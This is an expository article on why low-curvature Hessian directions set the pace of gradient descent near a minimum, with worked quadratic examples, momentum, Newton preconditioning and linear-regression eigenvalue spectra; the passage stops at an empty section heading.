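# Why low-curvature directions set the pace of gradient descent near a minimum

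## Gradient descent, the Hessian and the claim to be tested

Gradient descent minimises a function by taking many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the function fastest. Variants of it train nearly every large machine-learning model. Close to a minimum, a smooth function usually looks like a bowl, but rarely a round one. It rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Gradient descent removes error along the steep directions in a few steps and error along the gentle ones slowly. Nearly all the remaining error should therefore end up along the gentle directions, and their curvature should set the pace from then on.

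It takes only a few lines to prove that low-curvature directions set the pace of gradient descent on a convex quadratic loss. Whether this holds for neural networks is much less settled, partly because "flat directions dominate late in training" can mean at least three things, and one of them can be true while another is false.

### The loss and the step

A model has parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network most of them are the weights on the connections between units. Write all of them as one long vector θ. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training data, usually an average over the training examples. (Terms vary. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of university course notes, calls the average the "cost" and keeps "loss" for a single example.)

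The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient descent step goes the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The length of a step is the learning rate η times the length of the gradient, so steps are shorter where the function is nearly flat. Progress is slow in some directions because the slope along them is small, which makes the correction along them small too.

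Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on all the training data at every step. This takes too much computation for a large data set, and *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) notes that even evaluating the loss once can be infeasible. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random sample, called a batch. The estimate is correct on average but differs from the full gradient at any particular step, and this difference is called gradient noise.

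### Curvature

The gradient describes the slope at one point. The Hessian H describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. It is a square table of second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

If the parameters move by a small vector δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, which usually points in a different direction from δ. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a nonzero vector v that H only multiplies by a number, so Hv = λv. That number, the eigenvalue λ, is the curvature of the loss along v. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, as many as there are parameters, and they can serve as a new set of axes. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a sharp direction, and one with a small or zero eigenvalue is a flat direction.

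Where the gradient is zero, the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues help classify the point. If all are positive, the loss curves upwards in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If any are negative, the point is not a minimum, and if there are both positive and negative eigenvalues, it is a saddle. If an eigenvalue is zero, the signs may not be enough to classify the point. Grosse's example is −w⁴, whose second derivative is zero at w = 0 even though the point is a maximum.

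The Hessian of a network with 150 million parameters has more than 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store in practice. Grosse describes how standard software can still multiply the Hessian by any vector, using about as much computation as a gradient takes. These products are enough to find the largest eigenvalues and to estimate how the rest are distributed.

### The loss around a minimum

Let θ* be a minimum and let δ = θ − θ* be the remaining error in the parameters. The second-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss near θ* with a constant, a linear term and a quadratic term:

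$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \nabla L(\theta^*)^\top \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The linear term vanishes. Suppose the gradient at θ* were some non-zero vector g. Moving the parameters by −εg, for a small enough positive ε, would change the loss by about −ε‖g‖², which is a decrease, and θ* would not be a minimum. So g is zero. Measure δ along the eigenvectors, with c₁, c₂ and so on as its components, and the quadratic term splits into separate pieces:

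$$L(\theta) - L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$$

The left side is the excess loss and the right side is the local quadratic model. Using eigenvectors ensures that no term mixes two directions. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network of the same shape. A perfect match therefore exists, so the minimum loss is zero and the quadratic term is the whole loss.

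The usual picture is a long, narrow valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently towards its lowest point. Parameters that start partway up a wall drop quickly in the sharp direction, across the valley, then move slowly in the flat direction, along the floor. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest is the condition number, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a measure of how elongated the level curves can be.

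### Three versions of the claim

Given enough steps of gradient descent near a minimum:

- (a) The remaining distance to the minimum comes to lie along the direction of lowest curvature.
- (b) The remaining excess loss comes to lie in that direction too.
- (c) The gradient, and with it each step, comes to point that way.

All three eventually hold on an ordinary quadratic bowl, but at different times. The squared distance is the sum of the cᵢ², so every direction counts equally. The excess loss weights each cᵢ² by the curvature λᵢ. Because the gradient is Hδ, its squared length weights each cᵢ² by λᵢ². A sharp direction can therefore account for almost none of the distance but most of the gradient.

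Suppose a valley has curvature 100 across and 1 along, the error starts at 1 in each direction, and the step size η is 0.005. Each step multiplies the error in a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the error across the valley halves at every step while the error along it shrinks by half a per cent. The flat direction's share of the error grows as follows.

| Steps taken | Share of squared distance | Share of excess loss | Share of squared gradient |
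|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 80% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 71% | 2% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

After four steps, (a) is true for practical purposes, (b) is mostly true, and (c) is still false. The lag here is a few steps, but in a network whose curvatures span many orders of magnitude, it can last longer than the training run.

Different authors have asserted different versions of the claim. Grosse states (b), that the low-curvature directions eventually dominate the loss. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) derive a form of (c) in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. To first order, a step multiplies the gradient by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, and this shrinks the component along the lowest curvature least. Repeated steps therefore turn the gradient towards the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.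 Gur-Ari and colleagues say that this argument breaks down for a whole network, where they found that the gradient instead lay mostly along a handful of the sharpest directions.

Bégout, Bolte and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient extremals, talwegs, valleys, and directional alignment for generic gradient descent*, proved (a) and (c) for non-quadratic functions. They define the valley floor, or talweg, as the line through the points where the slope is gentlest for a given height. Near a strict minimum where the Hessian has distinct eigenvalues, the gradient on that line is exactly an eigenvector for the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. From almost every starting point, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to a minimum, and both the remaining error and the steps line up with the floor. Version (b) follows from (a) here, because the quadratic term makes up nearly all of the excess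 loss close to a strict minimum.

Curvature of the floor itself can slow this down. On a quadratic, the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues sets how fast the direction settles. Bégout and colleagues add one term to a two-parameter bowl:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12\lambda_1 x_1^2 + \tfrac12\lambda_2 x_2^2 + a\,x_1^2 x_2$$

The error left along x₁ now keeps pushing x₂ away from zero. If λ₂ is more than twice λ₁, the angle between the error and the flat direction shrinks only as fast as the error along x₁, however large λ₂ is. The theorem also describes only the limit, and doesn't guarantee that a run of ordinary length gets close to it.

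### Why the slow directions matter

Gradient descent may use most steps of a long run to reduce the loss along directions that held very little of it at the start. In the valley above, the first four steps remove 98.7 per cent of the excess loss, and removing nine tenths of the remainder takes another 196 steps. If training follows the same pattern, the low-curvature directions determine how long a run has to be, and methods that speed up progress only along the high-curvature directions will barely shorten it.

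In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the loss typically drops fast and then declines slowly for the rest of the run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes this pattern and describes the parameters as moving along the floor of a river valley while oscillating across it. The pattern alone is weak evidence that low-curvature directions set the pace, because gradient noise or a loss landscape that changes during training could also produce a long slow phase.

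Slow progress along low-curvature directions is not always a drawback. Grosse cautions that these directions may be unimportant for a given model, or even harmful to optimise because they correspond to overfitting. *Why Momentum Really Works* gives the example of fitting a polynomial to data points by gradient descent, where the components that converge slowest are also the most sensitive to noise in the data, so stopping early can give a better model.

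### What the claim assumes

This analysis applies only if the loss has a minimum, and some losses have none. In a simple classification problem that Gur-Ari and colleagues solve, the weights grow without limit, logarithmically in the number of steps, and the loss keeps falling without reaching a lowest value. Even where a minimum exists, a training run may stop far short of it. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with a language model of 150 million parameters, expanding the loss around points along the training run where the gradient is not zero, so the linear term stays.

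The claim requires the loss to be constant along any direction in which the Hessian at the minimum has a zero eigenvalue. There is then no error to remove along that direction and the gradient has no component that way, so the claim applies to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue instead. Gur-Ari and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why (c) fails in networks. If the loss rises along such a direction, it does so through fourth-order or higher terms that the quadratic model omits, and such losses have to be treated separately. Grosse assumes for simplicity that there are no zero eigenvalues, then remarks that real networks have a great many.

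Many small nonzero eigenvalues can also blur the claim. Bégout and colleagues assume that all eigenvalues differ, so that one direction is the flattest. In linear regression with many small eigenvalues, the low end of the spectrum is so crowded that no single direction dominates the remaining error within a realistic run, and a whole group of directions converges slowly. The starting point also matters a little. On a quadratic, parameters that start with no error along the flattest direction never acquire any, though almost no starting point has that property.

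The quadratic model has to stay accurate throughout the run. The other reason Gur-Ari and colleagues give is doubt that it does so at late times. Very wide neural networks come close to satisfying this assumption because their parameters barely move, and a small network started near its optimum satisfies it by construction. The assumption is less likely to hold when a network is trained with only its sharpest directions, or without them, because the Hessian changes during training. On the language model, Meterez and colleagues found that the local quadratic model failed almost immediately early in training but held well near the end.

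The claim assumes that the step is small enough. If η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, the error along the sharpest direction grows. Bégout and colleagues show that on a quadratic, for η between 2/(λ_min + λ_max) and 2/λ_max, gradient descent still converges but the sharpest direction is the slowest to settle, which reverses the claim. The parameters then jump from one wall of the valley to the other, with the error lined up across it. In the valley above, this band runs only from about 0.0198 to 0.02, but it matters because full-batch training of neural networks tends to raise the largest eigenvalue until η reaches the 2/λ_max limit. The small-step assumption is therefore hardest to justify for full-batch training at the largest stable step.

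Finally, the gradient has to be exact. Noise from random batches keeps pushing the parameters up the valley walls, so the error across the valley settles above zero and continues to add to the loss and, even more, to the gradient. Meterez and colleagues again relaxed this assumption by training the language model on batches as small as a single text sequence.

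## A quadratic loss with three parameters

A quadratic loss with exact gradients and a small fixed step can meet all of these conditions, and a few lines of algebra then give the entire path of gradient descent. Linear regression is a practical example. It fits a weighted sum of input features to numerical targets by minimising the squared error, so its loss is exactly quadratic in the weights. In *A Toy Model*, an earlier chapter of the same course notes, Grosse advises checking whether puzzling behaviour in neural networks also occurs in linear regression.

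### One factor per direction

On a quadratic, the gradient is exactly Hδ, where δ is the remaining error. Subtracting θ* from both sides of the gradient descent update gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta H\delta_t = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_t$$

Now split the starting error along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, so that δ₀ is the sum of the pieces cᵢvᵢ. Since Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, the matrix I − ηH turns vᵢ into (1 − ηλᵢ)vᵢ. Each step multiplies the error along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ and moves none of it into the other directions. After t steps,

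$$\delta_t = \sum_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\, c_i v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(\theta_t) - L(\theta^*) = \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}$$

The eigenvalue appears twice in each term of the loss. The factor in front weights the error, and the one inside the bracket sets how fast the error shrinks.

We can use the eigenvectors as axes because rotating the axes doesn't change the path of gradient descent. Grosse suggests drawing the steps on a contour plot and then turning the paper, which turns the path but leaves it otherwise the same. Unlike the error along a single eigenvector, the error in a parameter is usually a sum of several exponentials, because the parameter mixes several eigenvectors. It can therefore fall quickly at first and then slowly.

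### Curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.1

Let the three eigenvalues be 10, 1 and 0.1, and call their eigenvectors the sharp, middle and flat directions. The error starts at 1 along each, so the excess loss starts at ½(10 + 1 + 0.1) = 5.55. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies the sharp error by 0.5, the middle error by 0.95 and the flat error by 0.995.

| Step | Excess loss | Sharp share (λ = 10) | Middle share (λ = 1) | Flat share (λ = 0.1) |
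|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.55 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.002% | 79.8% | 20.1% |
| 50 | 0.0332 | about 0 | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 0.0184 | about 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The sharp direction accounts for the largest share of the loss only at steps 0 and 1. The middle direction does so from step 2 to step 24, and the flat direction from step 25 onwards, by which point the loss has fallen to 1.4 per cent of its starting value.

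Once only the flat term is left, the loss halves about every 69 steps. Grosse derives the general result that each step eventually multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ_min)², where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. With loss on a logarithmic axis, the curve falls steeply, bends and then straightens, and the slope of the straight part gives λ_min.

As in the two-parameter valley, the error lines up with the flat direction before the gradient does. At step 50 the flat direction accounts for 99 per cent of the squared distance, 91 per cent of the excess loss and only 51 per cent of the squared gradient. Bégout and colleagues bound both misalignments for gradient flow, the continuous path that gradient descent follows as the learning rate goes to zero. Both bounds shrink like e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)τ), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two smallest eigenvalues and τ = ηt is rescaled time, but the gradient's bound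 is larger by a factor of the condition number, which is a worst case. In this bowl, the delay comes from the tenfold ratio between the middle and flat curvatures, and it lasts about 50 steps.

### The stability limit

A larger learning rate would speed up the flat direction. Halving the error in that direction at every step would require η = 5, but each step would then multiply the error in the sharp direction by 1 − 50 = −49.

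The change in error along an eigenvector at each step depends only on the product ηλ. If ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks and keeps its sign. If it is exactly 1, the error vanishes in a single step, so a learning rate of 1/λ_max removes the sharpest component at once, as *Eigen-componentwise convergence of SGD on quadratic programming* (2024) notes. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. At 2, the error alternates in sign without shrinking, and above 2 it grows.

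Gradient descent therefore converges from every starting point only if η is below 2/λ_max, which is 0.2 here. At η = 0.21, the error in the sharp direction grows by 10 per cent a step and is 117 times its starting size after 50 steps.

The sharpest direction sets this limit on η, which slows progress along the flattest direction. With η below 2/λ_max, the factor along the flattest direction stays above 1 − 2/κ, where κ is the condition number λ_max/λ_min. Here κ is 100, so the error in that direction shrinks by less than 2 per cent per step, however η is tuned. Grosse estimates that, with η at the limit, the loss along the flattest direction after t steps is roughly e^(−4t/κ) times its starting value. With a condition number of a million, each tenfold drop in the loss would then take more than half a million steps. The lecture notes *Convex Quadratics I* give the usual summary that the number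 of steps grows in proportion to κ but only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

### Many eigenvalues and a moving front

In the three-parameter bowl, it is nearly right to say that the smallest eigenvalue sets the pace for most of a long run, because there are so few directions. The claim is wrong for a loss with many eigenvalues.

Suppose every direction starts at distance 1. When ηλ is small, (1 − ηλ)^t is close to e^(−λτ), so at time τ the excess loss along a direction with curvature λ is

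$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\, e^{-2\lambda\tau}$$

and it is falling at the rate λ²e^(−2λτ). Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows where each expression is largest. The remaining loss peaks at λ = 1/(2τ), and the rate of progress peaks at λ = 1/τ. A direction with curvature 1/τ has lost 63 per cent of its error by then. One ten times sharper has lost more than 99.99 per cent, so it has nothing left to contribute. One ten times flatter has lost less than 10 per cent and has barely begun.

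The front of slow directions therefore moves steadily towards lower curvature. *Convex Quadratics II*, a later part of the same lecture notes, derives this front without the exponential approximation. For η = 1/λ_max, the weight λ(1 − ηλ)^(2t) peaks at λ = λ_max/(2t + 1), and the peak narrows as it moves towards zero.

Adding two flatter directions to the bowl, with eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.001, makes the front visible. The shares below are for gradient flow.

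| τ | Steps at η = 0.05 | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 1 | 20 | about 0 | 59% | 36% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 200 | about 0 | about 0 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 100 | 2,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 62% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | over 99.9% |

At τ = 1, 10 and 100, about 94 per cent of the current progress comes from the direction with curvature 1/τ. The flattest direction accounts for more than half of the remaining loss only from about step 2,560, when the total loss has fallen to 0.014 per cent of its starting value. A run of 200 steps would look much the same without that direction.

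The flattest direction takes even longer to dominate the loss when other eigenvalues are close to the smallest. If the two smallest eigenvalues were 0.001 and 0.0011, the loss along the sharper direction would not fall to half the loss along the flatter one until τ was nearly 4,000. By then the loss along each would have fallen by more than 99.9 per cent. With thousands of small eigenvalues, the late pace depends on how many are close to the smallest and on the initial error along their directions.

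Very flat directions can't keep the loss high indefinitely, because they never contribute much to it. With η = 1/λ_max, *Convex Quadratics II* bounds the excess loss after t steps by λ_max‖δ₀‖²/(2(2t + 1)), regardless of the smallest eigenvalue. A long tail of tiny eigenvalues can therefore slow the loss's decline to a rate like 1/t, but no slower for a given starting distance.

The assumption of equal starting distances matters too. The same notes consider starting errors proportional to λ^s, an example of a source condition. The remaining loss peaks at about λ = (1 + 2s)/(2τ). If s is positive, the flat directions start close to their targets and the peak is at a higher curvature. If s is close to −½, every direction starts with about the same loss, and the flattest direction has the largest share of the remaining loss almost from the first step.

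### When the flattest direction does not take over

A smaller starting error along the flat direction delays the takeover, but only a starting error of exactly zero prevents it. If the error starts at 0.1 instead of 1, the flat direction overtakes the middle one at step 75 instead of step 25. Each further tenfold reduction delays it by another 50 steps.

Now suppose the loss is constant along the flat direction, so its curvature is 0 instead of 0.1. After 50 steps the excess loss is 0.003, all of it along the middle direction. The parameters never move along the flat direction, so gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point. In linear regression that starts from zero weights, this is the solution with the smallest weights. Grosse also treats the case where the curvature is zero but the slope is not. The parameters then move by the same amount at every step, and the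 loss has no minimum. A squared error can't fall below zero, so this can't happen in linear regression.

With a large enough step, the sharp direction becomes the slowest to converge. At η = 0.199, just inside the stability limit, each step multiplies the error by −0.99 in the sharp direction, 0.801 in the middle one and 0.9801 in the flat one, so the sharp error shrinks by only 1 per cent per step. After 100 steps the excess loss is 0.67, more than 99 per cent of it along the sharp direction. With η = 0.05 it would be 0.018.

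### The best fixed step

The slowest factor always belongs to either the smallest or the largest eigenvalue, since 1 − ηλ changes steadily with λ. Raising η improves the factor at the flat end and, past 1/λ_max, worsens it at the sharp end. The best compromise makes the two equal in size:

$$1 - \eta\lambda_{\min} = \eta\lambda_{\max} - 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \eta = \frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad \text{factor} = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$$

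For the three-parameter bowl, η is about 0.198 and the factor is 99/101, or 0.980. The sharp and flat errors now shrink at the same rate, so the flat direction always accounts for half of the remaining distance but only 1 per cent of the remaining loss.

This step size gives the fastest eventual rate, but after 100 steps it leaves an excess loss of 0.092, five times as much as η = 0.05 does, because it is slow to remove the sharp error, which accounted for 90 per cent of the loss. It overtakes η = 0.05 only after about 154 steps. In practice the smallest eigenvalue is often unknown, and *Convex Quadratics I* recommends η = 1/λ_max, which needs only an upper bound on the curvature.

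The table compares these choices with two other kinds of update on the same bowl.

| Update | Size of factor along λ = 10, 1, 0.1 | Excess loss, step 50 | Excess loss, step 100 | Largest share at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.05 | 0.5, 0.95, 0.995 | 0.033 | 0.018 | flat, 99.9% |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.199 | 0.99, 0.801, 0.980 | 1.8 | 0.67 | sharp, 99.9% |
| Best fixed step, η ≈ 0.198 | 0.980, 0.802, 0.980 | 0.68 | 0.092 | sharp, 99% |
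| Heavy-ball momentum, best settings | 0.818 in all three | 0.00008 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | sharp, 99.99% |
| Newton, η = 0.05 | 0.95 in all three | 0.033 | 0.0002 | sharp, 90% |

Much of the slowness comes from keeping the learning rate fixed. In exact arithmetic, three gradient descent steps with learning rates 0.1, 1 and 10, in that order, reach the minimum of the three-parameter bowl. The first step removes the error along the sharp direction, the second removes it along the middle direction, and the third removes it along the flat direction. Learning rates of 1 and 10 are far above the stability limit, but earlier steps have already removed the error along the directions where they would amplify it. With rounding, small errors would remain along those directions and grow.

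When there are many eigenvalues, taking one step for each is impractical. *Convex Quadratics I* describes a schedule, built from the Chebyshev polynomials, that spreads a planned number of learning rates between 1/λ_max and 1/λ_min. The number of steps then grows with √κ instead of κ. The schedule requires knowing both extreme eigenvalues and the length of the run in advance. The conjugate gradient method requires neither, and it would also minimize this loss in at most three steps.

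### Momentum

In the 1960s iterative methods mostly computed each new point from the previous one alone. Polyak (1964), in *Some methods of speeding up the convergence of iteration methods*, observed that such methods are simple but often converge very slowly, and that using several earlier points costs little more and can speed them up substantially. The method that people now call momentum, or the heavy-ball method, adds to each step a fraction β of the step before:

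$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t) + \beta(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

In course notes from Georgia Tech, Davenport and Romberg derive this rule from the motion of an object with mass. The steps build up when successive gradients point the same way and partly cancel when the gradients alternate in sign, as they do across a narrow valley.

On a quadratic the eigenvectors still evolve separately. The error c along one of them satisfies

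$$c_{t+1} = (1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,c_t - \beta\,c_{t-1}$$

Trying a solution of the form σ^t gives the equation σ² − (1 + β − ηλ)σ + β = 0. Its two roots are complex when ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)². They are then conjugates with the same magnitude, which must be √β because their product is β. The error therefore oscillates, and its amplitude shrinks by a factor of √β per step, regardless of the curvature λ within this range.

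Momentum therefore creates a curvature threshold, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto give as (1 − √β)²/η. Directions with curvature between this threshold and the stability limit all converge at the same rate. Below the threshold, the roots are real, one of them is larger than √β, and the error shrinks slowly towards zero without oscillating.

The best settings place the smallest eigenvalue exactly at the lower edge of the range and the largest at the upper edge. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* gives the resulting factor as

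$$\sqrt\beta = \frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}$$

which is 9/11 for this bowl, with β about 0.67 and η about 0.33. The learning rate is above plain gradient descent's limit of 0.2, because momentum raises that limit to (2 + 2β)/λ_max. The best fixed step takes about 115 steps for each tenfold reduction in the error, and the rate of 9/11 takes about 11.

This speed comes at a price early in the run. At both edges of the range the two roots coincide, which adds a factor that grows with t. If the bowl starts from rest, the sizes of the sharp and flat errors are

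$$\left(1+\tfrac{20}{11}t\right)\left(\tfrac{9}{11}\right)^t \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\tfrac{2}{11}t\right)\left(\tfrac{9}{11}\right)^t$$

The sharp error first grows, reaching 3.7 at step 4, and the loss climbs to 12 times its starting value. The loss is not below that of plain gradient descent with η = 0.05 until step 32. In the long run the sharp error is ten times the flat error, so almost all the remaining loss lies along the sharpest direction, the opposite of what happens with a small fixed step. Goh cautions that these settings guarantee only the fastest eventual rate.

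With more ordinary settings, directions of low enough curvature are slow again. For η = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the threshold is a curvature of about 0.053. All three eigenvalues lie above it, so momentum multiplies the error in each of their directions by 0.949 per step. In a direction with curvature 0.001, far below the threshold, momentum multiplies the error by 0.9995 per step, while plain gradient descent would multiply it by 0.99995. Momentum is therefore ten times as fast here, a speed-up of 1/(1 − β). Every direction far below the threshold gets about the same speed-up, so flatter directions still converge more slowly.

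Other ways of combining past gradients cannot do much better than momentum in general. *Why Momentum Really Works* illustrates this with a long chain of parameters, based on a construction by Yurii Nesterov. The loss pulls the first parameter towards 1 and each parameter towards its neighbours. If all of them start at zero, only one more parameter can begin to move at each step, so the hundredth cannot move before step 100. When the chain is long enough, this gives a lower bound on the error that shrinks by the same factor per step as momentum's error, (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). The bound applies to methods that add up past gradients, even with a separate step size for each parameter.

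### Newton steps and preconditioning

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian before taking a step. Since the gradient is Hδ, the inverse cancels the Hessian, and each step multiplies every error component by the same factor, 1 − η. With η = 1, the parameters reach the minimum in one step.

The comparison with gradient descent is clearer at the smaller step size in the table, η = 0.05. Newton's method then shrinks every error by 5 per cent per step, which is much slower than gradient descent along the sharp direction and much faster along the flat one. Because all the errors shrink at the same rate, the sharp, middle and flat shares of its loss stay at 90.1, 9.0 and 0.9 per cent. After 50 steps the two methods have nearly the same loss, 0.033, but most of the loss is along the sharp direction for Newton's method and along the flat direction for gradient descent.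 Over the next 50 steps gradient descent does not quite halve its loss, while Newton's method cuts its loss by a factor of about 170.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain this as making the bowl round. Replacing the parameters x by z = H^(1/2)x stretches each eigenvector axis by the square root of its curvature, which makes every curvature 1 in the new coordinates. Gradient descent in z is Newton's method in x. Stretching the axes changes which directions are slow, whereas rotating them would not.

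Inverting the Hessian is impractical for a large network. Preconditioning replaces it with a matrix B that is easier to invert, and the update uses B⁻¹∇L. The factors become 1 − ημ, where the μ are the eigenvalues of B⁻¹H. The speed then depends on the condition number of B⁻¹H instead of that of H, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acceleration of convergence* explains for systems of linear equations.

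An imperfect preconditioner can change which direction is slowest. Suppose the bowl's three eigenvectors line up with its three parameters, with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.1. If B has 10, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, the effective curvatures are 1, 1 and 0.1. The flat direction is still the slowest, but the condition number has fallen from 100 to 10. If B has 10, 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the effective curvatures are 1, 0.1 and 1, and the middle direction is now the slowest. The slow directions are those where B most overstates the curvature, and they need not be flat.

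Another weakness of preconditioners that rescale each parameter separately, as the optimiser Adam does, is that their effect depends on the direction of the axes. Grosse warns that the freedom to rotate the axes does not extend to these methods. If a two-parameter valley has curvature 100 across and 1 along, and runs at 45 degrees to both parameter axes, the curvature along each axis is 50.5. Dividing both components of the gradient by 50.5 only changes the learning rate, so the condition number is still 100.

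## Linear regression with many small eigenvalues

Take linear regression on n examples, each with a vector x_k of p input features and a target y_k. For weights w, the loss is half the average squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_k - y_k)^2$$

The gradient is the average of (w·x_k − y_k)x_k. If the weights change by δ, the gradient changes by the average of x_k(x_k·δ), so the Hessian is

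$$H = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k x_k^\top$$

H does not depend on the targets. When every feature has mean zero, H is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the curvature along a unit vector v is the average of (v·x_k)², the variance of the feature combination v·x. A slow direction is therefore a combination of features that hardly varies in the data. Moving the weights in that direction barely changes any prediction, so the gradient along it is small.

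Suppose a model predicts a heating bill from two thermometers on the same outside wall. Both readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The curvature is 1.98 along the direction that raises both weights together and 0.02 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Gradient descent quickly learns how the bill depends on temperature but takes 99 times as long to learn how to divide the weight between the thermometers.

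### Random inputs, and inputs that are not centred

The spectrum of a matrix is its full set of eigenvalues. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, computed it for a single linear unit with random inputs, and gave more detail in a conference paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*. They assumed that all inputs are independent, with the same mean m and variance v. The result depends on r = n/p, the number of examples per input. If r is below 1, a fraction 1 − r of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n examples can span only n directions. The others spread over the range

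$$\frac{v\,(1-\sqrt r)^2}{r} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{v\,(1+\sqrt r)^2}{r}$$

These inputs all have the same true variance, so with unlimited data the loss would curve equally in every direction. The low-curvature directions come entirely from the limited sample. The condition number is 9 with four examples per input and about 480 with 1.2. With exactly one example per input, the lower edge of the eigenvalue spectrum reaches zero.

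Le Cun and colleagues measured learning time as the condition number times r, the number of training examples per input, because each step processes the whole training set. This learning time diverges at r = 1, falls to a minimum at r = 5.83 and then rises in proportion to r, because extra examples add computation to each step without reducing the condition number much. They checked this by training a linear unit with 100 inputs until its error was within 0.001 of the minimum. The learning time peaked at one example per input, as predicted, and was shortest between four and five.

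A nonzero input mean makes one eigenvalue larger than the rest. With many examples, the eigenvalue along the direction that raises all the weights together is pm² + v, and the others all equal v. For 100 features spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is ½ and v is 1/12, so the largest eigenvalue is about 25 and the other 99 are about 0.083, a condition number of 301. Subtracting the mean from each feature reduces the condition number to 1. The 99 flat directions keep the same curvature, but the learning rate can be larger because the sharp direction no longer limits it.

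Le Cun and colleagues used this to explain why networks train faster when their units' outputs are symmetric about zero, as with the hyperbolic tangent, than when they lie between 0 and 1. One layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so outputs with a non-zero mean create the same large eigenvalue. The researchers also recommended giving each unit a learning rate inversely proportional to its number of inputs. For multi-layer networks this is a heuristic, since it treats each unit as a separate regression. They cautioned that correlated inputs might have a quite different spectrum.

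### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Correlation commonly arises when data have many coordinates but vary almost entirely along a few directions. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) studies inputs (x, σy), where x varies by ordinary amounts along a flat surface, y is independent random noise with variance 1, and σ is small. The target depends only on x.

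With enough data, the covariance matrix splits into two blocks, the covariance of x and σ² times the identity, where σ is the standard deviation of the off-surface coordinates. The curvature in every direction off the surface is σ², so gradient flow shrinks the error there as e^(−σ²τ), which takes a time of order 1/σ². This is of order 100 for σ = 0.1 and 10,000 for σ = 0.01. If σ is zero, the off-surface weights stay at their starting values.

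He and colleagues proved that, when the number of examples is much larger than 1/σ², the same rate holds near the solution for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no non-linear step between them. In a simulation with two coordinates on the surface and one off it, they recorded when each weight came within 10⁻⁶ of its final value. The time for the off-surface weight grew as 1/σ².

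Depth can also produce a slow phase unrelated to curvature at the minimum. In a ten-layer example with σ = 0.05, the weights drifted close to the origin and stayed there for about 60,000 steps, because each layer's gradient is tiny when the product of the other layers' weights is tiny. After they left, the on-surface weight converged quickly, but the off-surface weight entered a second long slow phase. It would be hard to tell the two phases apart from the loss curve alone.

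Training until the off-surface weight converges often isn't worthwhile. Its ideal value is zero, but in a finite sample the noise coordinate has a chance correlation, of order 1/√n, with the part of the target a linear model can't fit. Fitting this correlation through a coordinate of size σ takes a weight of order 1/(σ√n), which is large unless n is at least about 1/σ². A large off-surface weight does little harm on new data as close to the surface as the training data, but it does more harm on data further away.

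### When the loss falls as a power of time

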